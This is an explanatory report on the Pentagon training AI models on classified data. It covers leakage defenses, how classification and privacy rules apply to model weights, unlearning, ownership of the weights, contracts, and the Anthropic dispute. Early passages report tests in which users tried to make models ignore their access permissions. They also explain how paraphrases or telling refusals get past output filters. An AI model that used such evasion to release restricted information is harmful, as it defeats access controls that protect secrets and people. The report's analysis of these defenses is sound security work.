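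The test used about 16,000 documents from a medical records system, with four roles and four permission levels for each role. Without controls, the models revealed restricted information in about 97 percent of test cases. Written permission rules reduced this to 9.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. PERMIT reduced the rates to 0 and 2.5 percent, respectively, and answers stayed about as accurate. When users tried to get Llama to ignore its permissions, it leaked restricted information in 14.0 percent of cases with written rules and 1.0 percent with PERMIT.

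Even a measured leak rate of zero leaves some risk. No leaks in 3,000 questions would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 questions a day that touched on restricted material could produce ten leaks a day. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as a supplement to existing access controls.

Neither study tested a model trained on restricted data, which is what the Pentagon would use. In the PERMIT experiments, the restricted records were in the model's input, where a retrieval filter could have removed them before the model ran. It is therefore unknown whether controls on activations can suppress a name that a model has memorized, particularly when a question gives no obvious sign that the answer will contain one.

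Output filters check the finished answer without changing the model's activations. A simple filter that blocks listed words or numbers would catch "twelve knots" but miss the same speed written as "about 22 kilometers an hour". A second language model could check the meaning and would probably catch the conversion, but it would also make mistakes. It would also need a description of what to block. A complete list of the agency's secrets would be at least as sensitive as the trained model, and everyone who maintained the filter might need access to all the compartments.

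Refusals can leak information too. If the radar analyst asks about speeds from eight to sixteen knots and the filter blocks only the answer for twelve, the analyst has learned the figure. Refusing every question about the submarine's sonar would prevent this but would make the model less useful to people who need unclassified facts about the sonar.

### Removing a secret or discouraging its release

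For each defense, the table shows whether a user without access to the secret would still be querying weights that had learned it.

| Defense | Has the user's model learned the secret? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secret stays in a retrieval store | No | Wrong labels or permissions; a copy of the secret in the training data |
| One model per access group | No | Staff put a report in the wrong training set |
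| One adapter per compartment | No | The software loads the wrong adapter, or staff sort a report wrongly |
| Differential privacy | Perhaps slightly, within a provable limit | The budget is too large, or many reports repeat the secret |
| TRAP | Perhaps slightly, with no provable limit | The secret appears in both halves of the data |
| AAAC or PERMIT | Yes, if it was in the training data | A question gets past the control |
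| Output filter | Yes, if it was in the training data | A paraphrase, or a refusal that gives the answer away |

Only the first three keep the secret out of the user's model, and their remaining weaknesses are mostly ones agencies already have with ordinary files. A security officer can check a label or a permission setting. With one shared model and a filter, the officer would have to judge whether any question that thousands of people might ask could expose the operative's name.

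The less certain methods are still useful as a second layer of protection. Differential privacy or TRAP could limit what a compartment's own users can extract, and a filter could catch careless disclosures. But for a source as exposed as the welder, none of these methods would justify letting someone outside the compartment use a model trained on the report. O'Donnell's sources did not say which of these defenses, if any, the Pentagon was considering.

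## Secrecy and intelligence rules that apply to a trained model

An agency that trains a model on a Top Secret report has to decide whether the model's weights are also Top Secret. The government has published no rule that settles the question. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the technology vendor Everforth ECS, asserts that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". That is one company's view, but the general rules on classified information mostly support the same conclusion.

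### Are the weights classified?

Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office oversees, covers any knowledge that can be communicated, "regardless of its physical form", so it doesn't matter that a model's weights are numbers rather than sentences. Under the order's rules on derivative classification, people who incorporate, paraphrase, restate or "generate in new form" information that is already classified must carry its markings over to the new product. Photocopying a document isn't derivative classification, because the copy is the same document with the same markings, but summarizing a classified report is, even if the summary doesn't repeat a single sentence.

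Training a model on a classified report arguably generates the report's contents in a new form. If the model can state that a sonar fails above twelve knots, the case for classifying it is clear. The case is much weaker if the model has learned only how human-source reports are laid out, since a blank form isn't secret. The Pentagon's manual, *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), tells staff to judge new material by what it "contains or reveals". Staff can read a memo to find out, but they can only question a model, and that can't rule out that its weights contain the twelve-knot figure.

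The manual also requires staff to classify from the markings on source documents or from a classification guide, not from memory or "general rules" about broad classes of information. Only an official with original classification authority, the power to decide that something is secret in the first place, can approve a guide. That official could settle the matter for one program by adding an entry on weights to its guide. To get an answer that binds the whole government, an agency head or ISOO's director can ask the Attorney General to interpret the executive order.

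Until someone does, the safest course is to protect the weights at the highest level found in the training data. Under a similar rule in the manual, staff with conflicting guidance protect the material at the highest level that any source specifies until an official resolves the conflict. The executive order gives another reason for caution, because it defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". If the model can produce the figure of twelve knots, a radar analyst with an account on it has that opportunity, even without asking about submarines.

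### Ninety-nine Secret reports and one Top Secret report

Suppose the naval office trains a model on 100 reports, 99 of them Secret and one, the welder's, Top Secret. Sean Bigley, a retired security-clearance lawyer, describes a similar case for ClearanceJobs, in which someone condenses four documents into a one-page briefing and uses only a few sentences from a Top Secret one. The whole page is Top Secret unless security officials decide otherwise.

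By that reasoning, the model is Top Secret too. It can't run on an IL6 system, which holds data only up to Secret, and an analyst cleared to read 99 of the 100 reports can't use it. The welder's report would also determine how long the model stays classified, because a derivative product takes the longest classification period of any of its sources.

The author of a briefing can mark each paragraph separately, so a colleague can cut the Top Secret parts and pass on the rest as Secret. Under the executive order, authors are to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A model's weights have no separately marked parts that someone could remove. The closest equivalent to an addendum would be to train a model on the 99 Secret reports and a separate adapter on the welder's report.

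The model's answers also need classification markings. A retrieval system can give its answer the highest marking among the passages it used. A trained model doesn't cite sources for its answer, so the analyst would have to check it against a classification guide or treat it as Top Secret by default. Busy analysts would probably choose the default, and a routine answer about the depth of a harbor would end up on the Top Secret network.

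Leaving out the welder's report would not guarantee a model classified no higher than Secret, because of classification by compilation. Under the executive order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) applies the same idea to items that are already secret, which can move to a higher level when combined. Suppose each of the 99 reports gives the date one foreign submarine entered dock. Each date alone is Secret, but together they cover every docking for six years. A foreign navy that saw them all would know that the Americans had someone watching the yard the whole time.

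Under the manual, officials may classify a collection only if the combination reveals something new and they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. Having a lot of information in one place is not a sufficient reason, so ninety-nine Secret reports on unrelated ports would normally stay Secret when collected together.

Compilation is harder to judge for a model than for a binder of reports. Models are trained partly to find connections that nobody has noticed, and no official can have ruled on those in advance. Under the executive order, an analyst who believes that new information needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Meanwhile, other users could get the same answer from the model. The problem could arise even in the Pentagon's planned unclassified stage, if a model trained on commercial satellite images revealed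 a pattern in American ship movements.

### ISOO's notice on AI

On March 30, 2026, thirteen days after O'Donnell's article, ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-01 on using AI with classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. In it, ISOO reminds agencies that all existing rules for protecting both kinds of information apply to AI systems. The notice also prohibits agency staff from entering either kind into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure "external to the agency's control", or to an environment without the necessary accreditation or protection.

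A public chatbot clearly fails this test, but an isolated model in an accredited data center should pass. The wording on external control leaves some doubt about centers in contractor-owned buildings, but ISOO probably didn't mean to ban them, because agencies already keep Secret and Top Secret data in contractors' clouds.

Most of the remaining guidance is procedural. Before an agency allows classified information on an AI system, ISOO wants the agency's technology and security chiefs to discuss the system's capabilities and risks with the staff who manage classified information and CUI. Agencies should also update their policies on both kinds of information. To help with those discussions, the notice describes three types of AI system. The examples in the last column are inferences from ISOO's descriptions.

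| Type | ISOO's description | A likely example at the naval office |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Takes in new data after deployment and may change its outputs or internal parameters as a result | A model that keeps training on analysts' questions |
| Closed | Behaves the same way after deployment unless developers or administrators change it | A model that engineers train on the reports and then leave fixed |
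| Asymmetric | Takes in outside information, but doesn't use or pass on what users enter beyond the session or a set boundary | A fixed model that searches a growing library |

The descriptions fit language models imperfectly. ISOO lists predictable, identical outputs as a feature of a closed system, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two analysts can get different answers to the same prompt even when the weights are fixed.

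The three types differ in how a system handles data after deployment, not in what it learned beforehand. The naval office's fine-tuned model would therefore count as closed even if it gave the twelve-knot figure to everyone who asked. ISOO set no separate requirements for the three types, and the notice has no rule on whether agencies may train models on classified data or how they should mark the weights.

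### Intelligence agencies and data about Americans

Intelligence agencies must also follow privacy rules. Under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, they may collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. The welder is a foreigner working in a foreign yard, but if the report also names an American engineer whose employer sold the yard a pump, the office must follow these procedures too.

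In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance on how those procedures apply to foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those OpenAI sells. Under this guidance (Intelligence Community, 2024), an agency that buys a commercial model has generally not "collected" the personal data in its training set. That could change if the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so.

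But if the agency fine-tunes the model on covered information, meaning data to which its privacy procedures apply, it must follow those procedures, including, where applicable, the rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing the data. The same applies to retrieval, which the guidance calls augmentation because the weights don't change. Before any training, the agency needs an authorized purpose and a finding that the use complies with its procedures. If the data came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency should first coordinate with the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office.

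Rules on searching can also apply to prompts. If an agency fine-tunes a model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, its analysts must follow that order's search rules when they prompt the model. An analyst who saves an answer about an American must follow the rules for information about Americans. The agency should also look for ways to trace the answer to the model that produced it.

The guidance covers only members of the intelligence community. Nine of them are in the Pentagon: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the NGA, the National Reconnaissance Office, and the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Naval intelligence would have to follow the guidance when training on the submarine reports, but a logistics command training a model on its own Secret shipping records would not.

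That boundary matters for a model shared across the Pentagon. The 2024 guidance does not authorize an intelligence agency to share a model trained on information it has collected, whether with another intelligence agency or anyone outside the intelligence community. Each proposal to share one needs separate legal review. The restriction isn't limited to data about Americans, so it would apply to a model trained on the welder's report even if the report left out the engineer's name. Naval intelligence could not rely on the 2024 guidance alone to share its model with the logistics command, or probably with an AI company's engineers.

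### Do rules for records fit a model?

Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (Journal of National Security Law & Policy, 2026) that these rules can't sensibly apply to weights. The rules assume that information comes in separate records that staff can find, share and delete. Feldman supports the guidance's lenient treatment of purchased models but objects to its treatment of fine-tuning, which he tests against the Pentagon's own privacy procedures.

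Those procedures normally let an agency keep unevaluated information about Americans for up to five years. When one training document reaches that limit, Feldman argues, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because it can't reliably remove the document's influence without retraining. The agency may share information only with people who need it, and before it shares a large volume, a senior official must certify that a smaller amount wouldn't be enough. But a model can't be shared in part, and each user might need permission to see every document in the training set. Searches must be narrow and justified in writing, but a prompt runs a calculation rather than looking up a record.

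Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to treat all this as a ban on fine-tuning. Agencies would then depend on commercial models they can't inspect, or on retrieval, which he considers slower and possibly less fluent. He wants officials to create a safe harbor, a legal exemption for models that pass memorization tests and filter personal information out of their answers. In the longer term, he would rewrite the privacy procedures to regulate what users can obtain from a model instead of what influenced its weights.

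A defender of the guidance could reply that the search rules exist to stop analysts from looking into Americans without a good reason. An analyst who types the pump engineer's name into a fine-tuned model is looking into an American, whether the software fetches a record or calculates an answer. The rules can govern that analyst's conduct without settling how the model holds information. Models also sometimes memorize personal details, so the engineer's name could come out of the weights much as it would come out of a file. Feldman acknowledges that risk but considers it increasingly manageable. His safe harbor would still require evidence that a model has not memorized covered information, and tests can detect memorization more easily than they can rule it out.

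The guidance may also leave more room for fine-tuning than Feldman expects. An agency could remove Americans' names before training, or use only reports it has already decided it may keep. It could also argue that "where applicable" excuses it from rules that make no sense for model weights. Feldman rejects that reading, arguing that the main command is mandatory and that careful lawyers will read the exception narrowly. His prediction about the lawyers may be right, but agencies haven't published their legal decisions on fine-tuning.

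His own example of a fine-tuned model on classified networks, Scale AI's Defense Llama, shows that some training can avoid the problem. Scale AI trained it on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence community guides, which are unlikely to contain much private information about Americans. The limit on sharing that he finds unworkable is close to what secrecy requires anyway, since the cautious rule is to let people use a model only if they are allowed to see all the secrets it was trained on. His argument is most convincing on deletion, because engineers can't reliably delete data from a model's weights as the rule requires.

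### Deleting a report after the model has learned from it

Suppose the naval office has fine-tuned a model on its fifty thousand reports. A year later, the five-year limit on keeping the information about the pump engineer expires, and nobody has found grounds to keep it longer. Staff can delete the report from the library and the search index within minutes. To remove the information from the model, engineers could retrain without the report, remove an adapter, or attempt what researchers call unlearning.

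Retraining from the company's original weights would take 64 GPUs about 16 minutes, on the earlier estimate, but testing and approving the new model would take far longer. To reduce the disruption, the office could retrain every three months and leave out any report due to expire before the next run. Each report would be removed at most three months early, and one round of testing could cover hundreds of deletions. A schedule wouldn't help if the office learned that it had collected a report unlawfully.

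Removing an adapter is the fastest option, but only if the engineers trained one. The report stops influencing the model as soon as the software stops loading the adapter. The model also loses everything the adapter learned from the other 49,999 reports until the engineers train a replacement, which would take about 11 minutes of computing. They could limit the loss by training a separate adapter on each year's reports, but then no adapter could learn a pattern that develops over several years.

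Unlearning tries to reverse the effect of one report while keeping the rest of the training. The simplest method changes a sign in the formula for updating weights:

new w = old w + η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on the report to be forgotten. Unlearning adds the last term to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training subtracts it to lower the loss. As the loss rises, the probability that the model gives the engineer's name might fall from 0.6 to 0.02. Developers usually mix in some normal training on other reports, because raising the loss without limit would damage the model.

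Unlearning does not undo the original training steps. Training on thousands of other reports has since changed the same weights, and there is no record of which part of each weight came from which report. The model might omit the name in response to one prompt and output it in response to another. If it produces the name less often than chance would predict, the gap could itself reveal that someone had removed it. Feldman cites a 2025 review by Sijia Liu and colleagues, which describes retraining from scratch as the usual gold standard and tracing influence to particular training data as infeasible. Unlearning could reduce the risk while a replacement model is tested, but it is poor evidence that the office has deleted anything.

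| Method | What is left of the report in the model | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without it | Nothing, if no other training report repeats its contents | The starting weights and the list of training files |
| Removing the adapter | Nothing, if the report was used only for that adapter | Whether the software still loads the adapter, and whether staff have destroyed it |
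| Unlearning | An unknown amount | Only the model's answers to the questions tried |

The office would also have to find everything made from the old model, including copies saved during training and any practice examples the model generated for its successor, since either could contain the engineer's name. A federal statute in *Title 50 War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum guidelines for tracking the systems that retraining or retiring a model would affect. The director must also set standards for documenting synthetic training data, which would include such practice examples. These rules would help an office trace the effects of a deletion, but they don't determine when a model must be retrained.

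### Training depends on the labels

All these rules rely on correct markings. If someone mislabels the welder's Top Secret report as Secret, engineers may put it in a Secret training set, and everyone will treat the resulting model as Secret. Under the executive order, information keeps the level an official gave it even if its other required markings are missing, so the report would still be Top Secret and the model should be on a Top Secret system.

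The Pentagon's classification labels are not very reliable. In an August 2026 request to industry, officials described a manual process with high error rates and frequent overclassification, and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. On October 5, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI for classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The trial will start within six months using the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for every original classification decision in the department.

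Lawrence doesn't connect the trial with training models on classified data, but such a reference would help with that training. Software could compare each report in a proposed training set with every relevant classification decision, including those from offices that the engineers had never heard of. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models ACME would use.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help correct labels that are too strict or too lax. He thought most information wasn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from many harmless-looking releases. Labeling mistakes are more serious when the documents are used to train a model, because one Top Secret report can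 raise the classification of a model trained on thousands of Secret ones.

A 2025 study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, gives some idea of how often software makes such mistakes. Gelbard and Hamilton trained language models to assign declassified government documents to their original levels. The standout model, DeBERTa, missed just under 30 percent of the Top Secret documents, though ACME may well do better. The researchers had limited data, some of it badly scanned, and they warned that the human labels they used as correct answers were uncertain.

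It would have to do much better to be trusted alone with a training set. If 500 of the naval office's fifty thousand reports were Top Secret, software that caught 70 percent of them would let 150 into the Secret set. Even software that caught 99.9 percent, with independent errors, would have a 39 percent chance of letting in at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

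## Who owns the data and the trained model, and which company staff get access

The naval office could learn from correct labels who may use its model, but not who owns it. When asked about ownership, the defense official told O'Donnell only that the Pentagon would keep its data. Training also uses the company's original weights and produces new weights or an adapter, and the engineers will remember what they learned when they work on their next project.

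| | At the naval office | Probable owner | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The fifty thousand reports | The Pentagon | The official's statement in March 2026 |
| Original weights | The commercial model that the company brings in | The company, which licenses them | None for training on classified data |
| Trained weights or adapter | What the training on the reports produces | Whoever the contract names | None |
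| Know-how | Which settings and kinds of example worked | Company staff keep it, within secrecy rules | Partial, in the July 2025 agreements |

Owning the reports doesn't automatically make the Pentagon the owner of a model trained on them. In full fine-tuning, every new weight is an old weight plus a small change. If training moves one weight from 0.4183 to 0.4186, the company supplied the first number and the training on the reports added 0.0003. A contract could divide the whole file in the same way:

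change = trained weights − original weights

The Pentagon might own the changes that training makes to the weights, and the company the original weights. But the changes are useless without the originals, so the Pentagon would still need permission to use the company's weights. Likewise, even if the Pentagon owned a 0.8-gigabyte adapter outright, it couldn't run the adapter after its license for the company's model expired.

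The license may therefore matter more than formal ownership. It would have to specify how long the Pentagon may run the trained model, for what purposes, and whether anyone except the company may change it. Restrictions on the original model could also carry over. For example, a license condition against using the company's weights in autonomous weapons would presumably cover a version trained on secret reports, unless the contract specified otherwise.

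Classification would keep the trained weights under the Pentagon's control, whoever owned them. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information that the government controls but doesn't own, and a company couldn't take classified weights back to its own offices. The company might insist that the Pentagon destroy the weights when the contract ended, but only the company's cleared staff could witness it.

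Know-how is the hardest of these to control. An engineer who spent six months on the naval project would have signed a nondisclosure agreement, which covers classified facts such as the existence of the submarine reports. It probably wouldn't cover general lessons, such as that two passes through the data worked better than three. A reviewer can check an engineer's notes before they leave the data center, but not what the engineer remembers. The company could use the general lessons in its next commercial model, while a competitor with no cleared engineers would have to discover them for itself.

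### The August 2025 guidance on intellectual property

The Pentagon was considering rights in trained models before the March report. On August 25, 2025, its acquisition office issued *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, guidance for officials who negotiate AI contracts. The fifteen-page document refers to retraining nine times, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis that quotes it at length.

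If a program will retrain models or move them between platforms, officials should plan how to secure rights to the training data, the model weights and the supporting documents. According to the guidance, rights to the weights determine whether the Pentagon can maintain and retrain a model and change its behavior. Possible goals for a program include tuning a model on "domain-specific data", letting the government or outside partners modify the system, and transferring it to other government platforms, other organizations or allies.

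The same list includes protecting technology that companies developed with their own money and weighing the cost of each right against its value, so officials aren't expected to demand every right. They are supposed to explain which rights they want and why. For the naval project, a sensible request might be permission to run the model for ten years, retrain it on new reports, and hire another cleared contractor to do the retraining. The naval office would not obviously need the right to sell the model or to inspect how the company built it.

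The guidance stems from a fear of vendor lock, in which a customer can't realistically leave its supplier. Trope traces this fear to the Pentagon's experience with aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots but had never obtained rights to the necessary technical data. Some parts manufacturers declined to provide it. GAO advised the Pentagon to secure such rights early, when it has the most bargaining power. In another review, GAO found programs that depended on a single supplier because they lacked these rights, and officials said this could raise costs and lengthen repairs.

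By law the Pentagon has unlimited rights in the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train people on it, but GAO notes that this category excludes detailed manufacturing data. The distinction is hard to apply to an AI model. A user manual would be enough to operate a model, but retraining it requires the weights and probably some of the company's training software, which are more like manufacturing data than operating instructions.

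AI also creates kinds of dependence that a transport plane doesn't. Larson, Lueck and Soltys (2026) define lock-in as what happens when proprietary architectures, data formats or links to other systems limit the government's ability to change suppliers. An adapter is an extreme case because it works with only one set of weights.

Trope mainly objects that the guidance refers to what happens "if the program will retrain models" without identifying who would retrain them. It could be the company, the Pentagon, both together or a competitor. In O'Donnell's account, the companies would do the training. If the contract allowed only the company to retrain the model, the naval office would need the company's help each time it had to remove an expired report from the model. If the contract gave a competitor the right to retrain it, the company might refuse to bid, because its weights are among its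 most valuable secrets. Trope adds that if the Pentagon bought the model as a service, it might be unable to change the weights without a special right of access.

He also suspects that the Pentagon wants retraining rights so it can use models in ways their makers have ruled out. In his example, a company supplies a model for aerial reconnaissance and the Pentagon retrains it to select targets for an armed drone. The wording about changing a model's behavior would allow that, but it would apply equally to teaching a model to read naval abbreviations, and the item just before it on the list is maintenance. The text alone is therefore weak evidence of the motive.

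The guidance came six weeks after the Pentagon signed its prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Trope explains that Anthropic's was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that can omit the clauses procurement regulations normally require. One of those clauses requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute. Under an other transaction agreement, that duty and the Pentagon's rights in trained weights both depend on what the two sides negotiated.

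### What the released contracts show

Some of what they negotiated is public because of a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described documents the outlet had obtained on the four agreements, each worth up to $200 million. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were to run for two years. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

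All four agreements include a provision on information sharing, which is the most relevant one for know-how. The Pentagon could give the companies sets of test questions for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Part of the stated purpose was to "inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and what they expected future models to do. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified sessions.

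Under the July 2025 agreements, companies were expected to learn from the Pentagon and use some of what they learned in their products. For example, if the naval office gave a company 500 unclassified questions about ship recognition and its model failed 200 of them, the company could collect better public photographs for its next version. The company would not train on any military document, but its commercial model would improve because of what the Pentagon had shared. The agreements also mention "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, which could cover this kind of work or something much closer to training on military files.

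The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better. The Pentagon argues in the contracts that the companies have the clearest view of what is coming. A company knows its unreleased models best, but it also has a reason to play down a fault that would delay a sale. For a model trained on classified data, the Pentagon would want its own people to run the memorization tests.

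Much of the rest is blacked out. The Pentagon added deliverables as the agreements grew, and the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended its agreement to classified networks, has a "System Oversight" section whose text is entirely blacked out. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but those companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet handed over, may have one. The Intercept's reporting quotes no clause on who owns a model's weights after training.

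### OpenAI's "Mission Models" and the refusal clause

One of OpenAI's tasks, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for use on national security problems, sounds closer to training than the others. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that an updated contract, labeled P00003, defined Mission Models as models designed for national security that had "minimal refusal rates".

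OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this was the final text. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before anyone signed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard this. Days after that, the lawyer said that version was not final and that the right one would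 follow, without saying when.

The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to the clause. The Pentagon's statement covers only active contracts, so it would also be true if the two sides had signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it on February 27. Neither has published the signed February 6 text, which would settle the matter. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for the clause at some point, since even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

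The released text doesn't describe the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, so the clause could have meant a sweeping change or a narrow one. Khlaaf read it as a request for a model with few or no safeguards. A model could also have a low refusal rate because its developer had trained it to stop refusing requests just because the material was marked Top Secret, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

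The task doesn't prove that OpenAI trained anything on classified data. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning, but OpenAI could fine-tune a model on invented documents in its own offices, or refine it by rewriting the instructions that accompany every prompt. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about Mission Models, but all the text below it is hidden. O'Donnell's article, published eighteen days later, described training on classified data as still under discussion.

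### What company engineers would have to see

The February 27 amendment is more specific about where OpenAI's cleared engineers would work than the company's published terms are. It provides for engineers to be embedded in the military and lets them work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of operation.

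An engineer in such a headquarters would be helping people use a finished model, and might look at an analyst's question or a wrong answer several times a day. The official who spoke to O'Donnell was describing the data for a future training project, and expected company staff to see it only in rare cases. A company could therefore have almost nobody reading the training files while a dozen of its engineers regularly saw classified material on other people's screens.

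How rarely company staff would need access to the classified data depends on the work. Preparing data is mostly programming, so engineers at the company's own offices could write the software that removes duplicates and converts file formats, and test it on mock reports. Government staff would run it inside the data center and might report that some files had failed to convert. Someone would then have to open a few of those files, but a naval analyst could do that and describe the problem to the engineers.

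The training run itself requires even less reading, because none of the work displays text from the reports. An engineer watches the loss, chip temperature and memory, and tokens processed per second. If a chip fails, the engineer removes it from the job and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

Finding a fault in the data, such as a table that the conversion software scrambled, may require someone to read the reports. If the loss jumps sharply at twelve points in the run, and the software was learning from 64 reports at each, that could mean checking 12 × 64 = 768 reports, about 1.5 percent of the fifty thousand. A naval analyst could again do this, but might not recognize what an experienced engineer would spot in seconds. If the office let the engineer open those reports, this would match the official's "rare cases" quite well.

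Testing is a less obvious way for engineers to reach the data. An engineer who has trained a model normally wants to ask it questions to see whether it has become more useful or started to repeat itself. Under the executive order's definition, an engineer with an account on the trained model may have access to everything in the training set without opening a single file. The official spoke of access to the data. If the Pentagon counted only the files that engineers opened, it could report a small number and miss most of what they could have learned. The Pentagon could instead have analysts type the questions and give the engineers only scores, but debugging a model from scores is slow.

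Any of this work would require people with security clearances, who are in limited supply. The company itself needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Engineers then need their own clearances, plus access to every compartment whose reports they might open. An agency with good reason to keep a compartment small may prefer to do the debugging itself, even if it does it badly.

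Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov was close to the opposite of OpenAI's. The company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, and the same court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the limits in its usage policy. Those limits existed only in a contract, but Anthropic and the Pentagon still disputed them. The resulting lawsuits are the best public evidence of how much influence the government will let a supplier keep.

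### The Anthropic dispute over control

Negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also thought that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

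The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. In his January strategy, Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, 2026, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until February 27 to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon issued formal supply-chain risk designations the following week.

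Trope points out that those two threats are hard to reconcile. One treats the company's product as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

The case split between two courts because the Pentagon used two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

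| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Section 3252 | Blocked the government's actions while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| August 27 | District court in California | Section 3252 | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

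In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic itself, but the court thought the government's own conduct undercut this argument. Officials had kept negotiating right after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

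The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be the defense secretary's job, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

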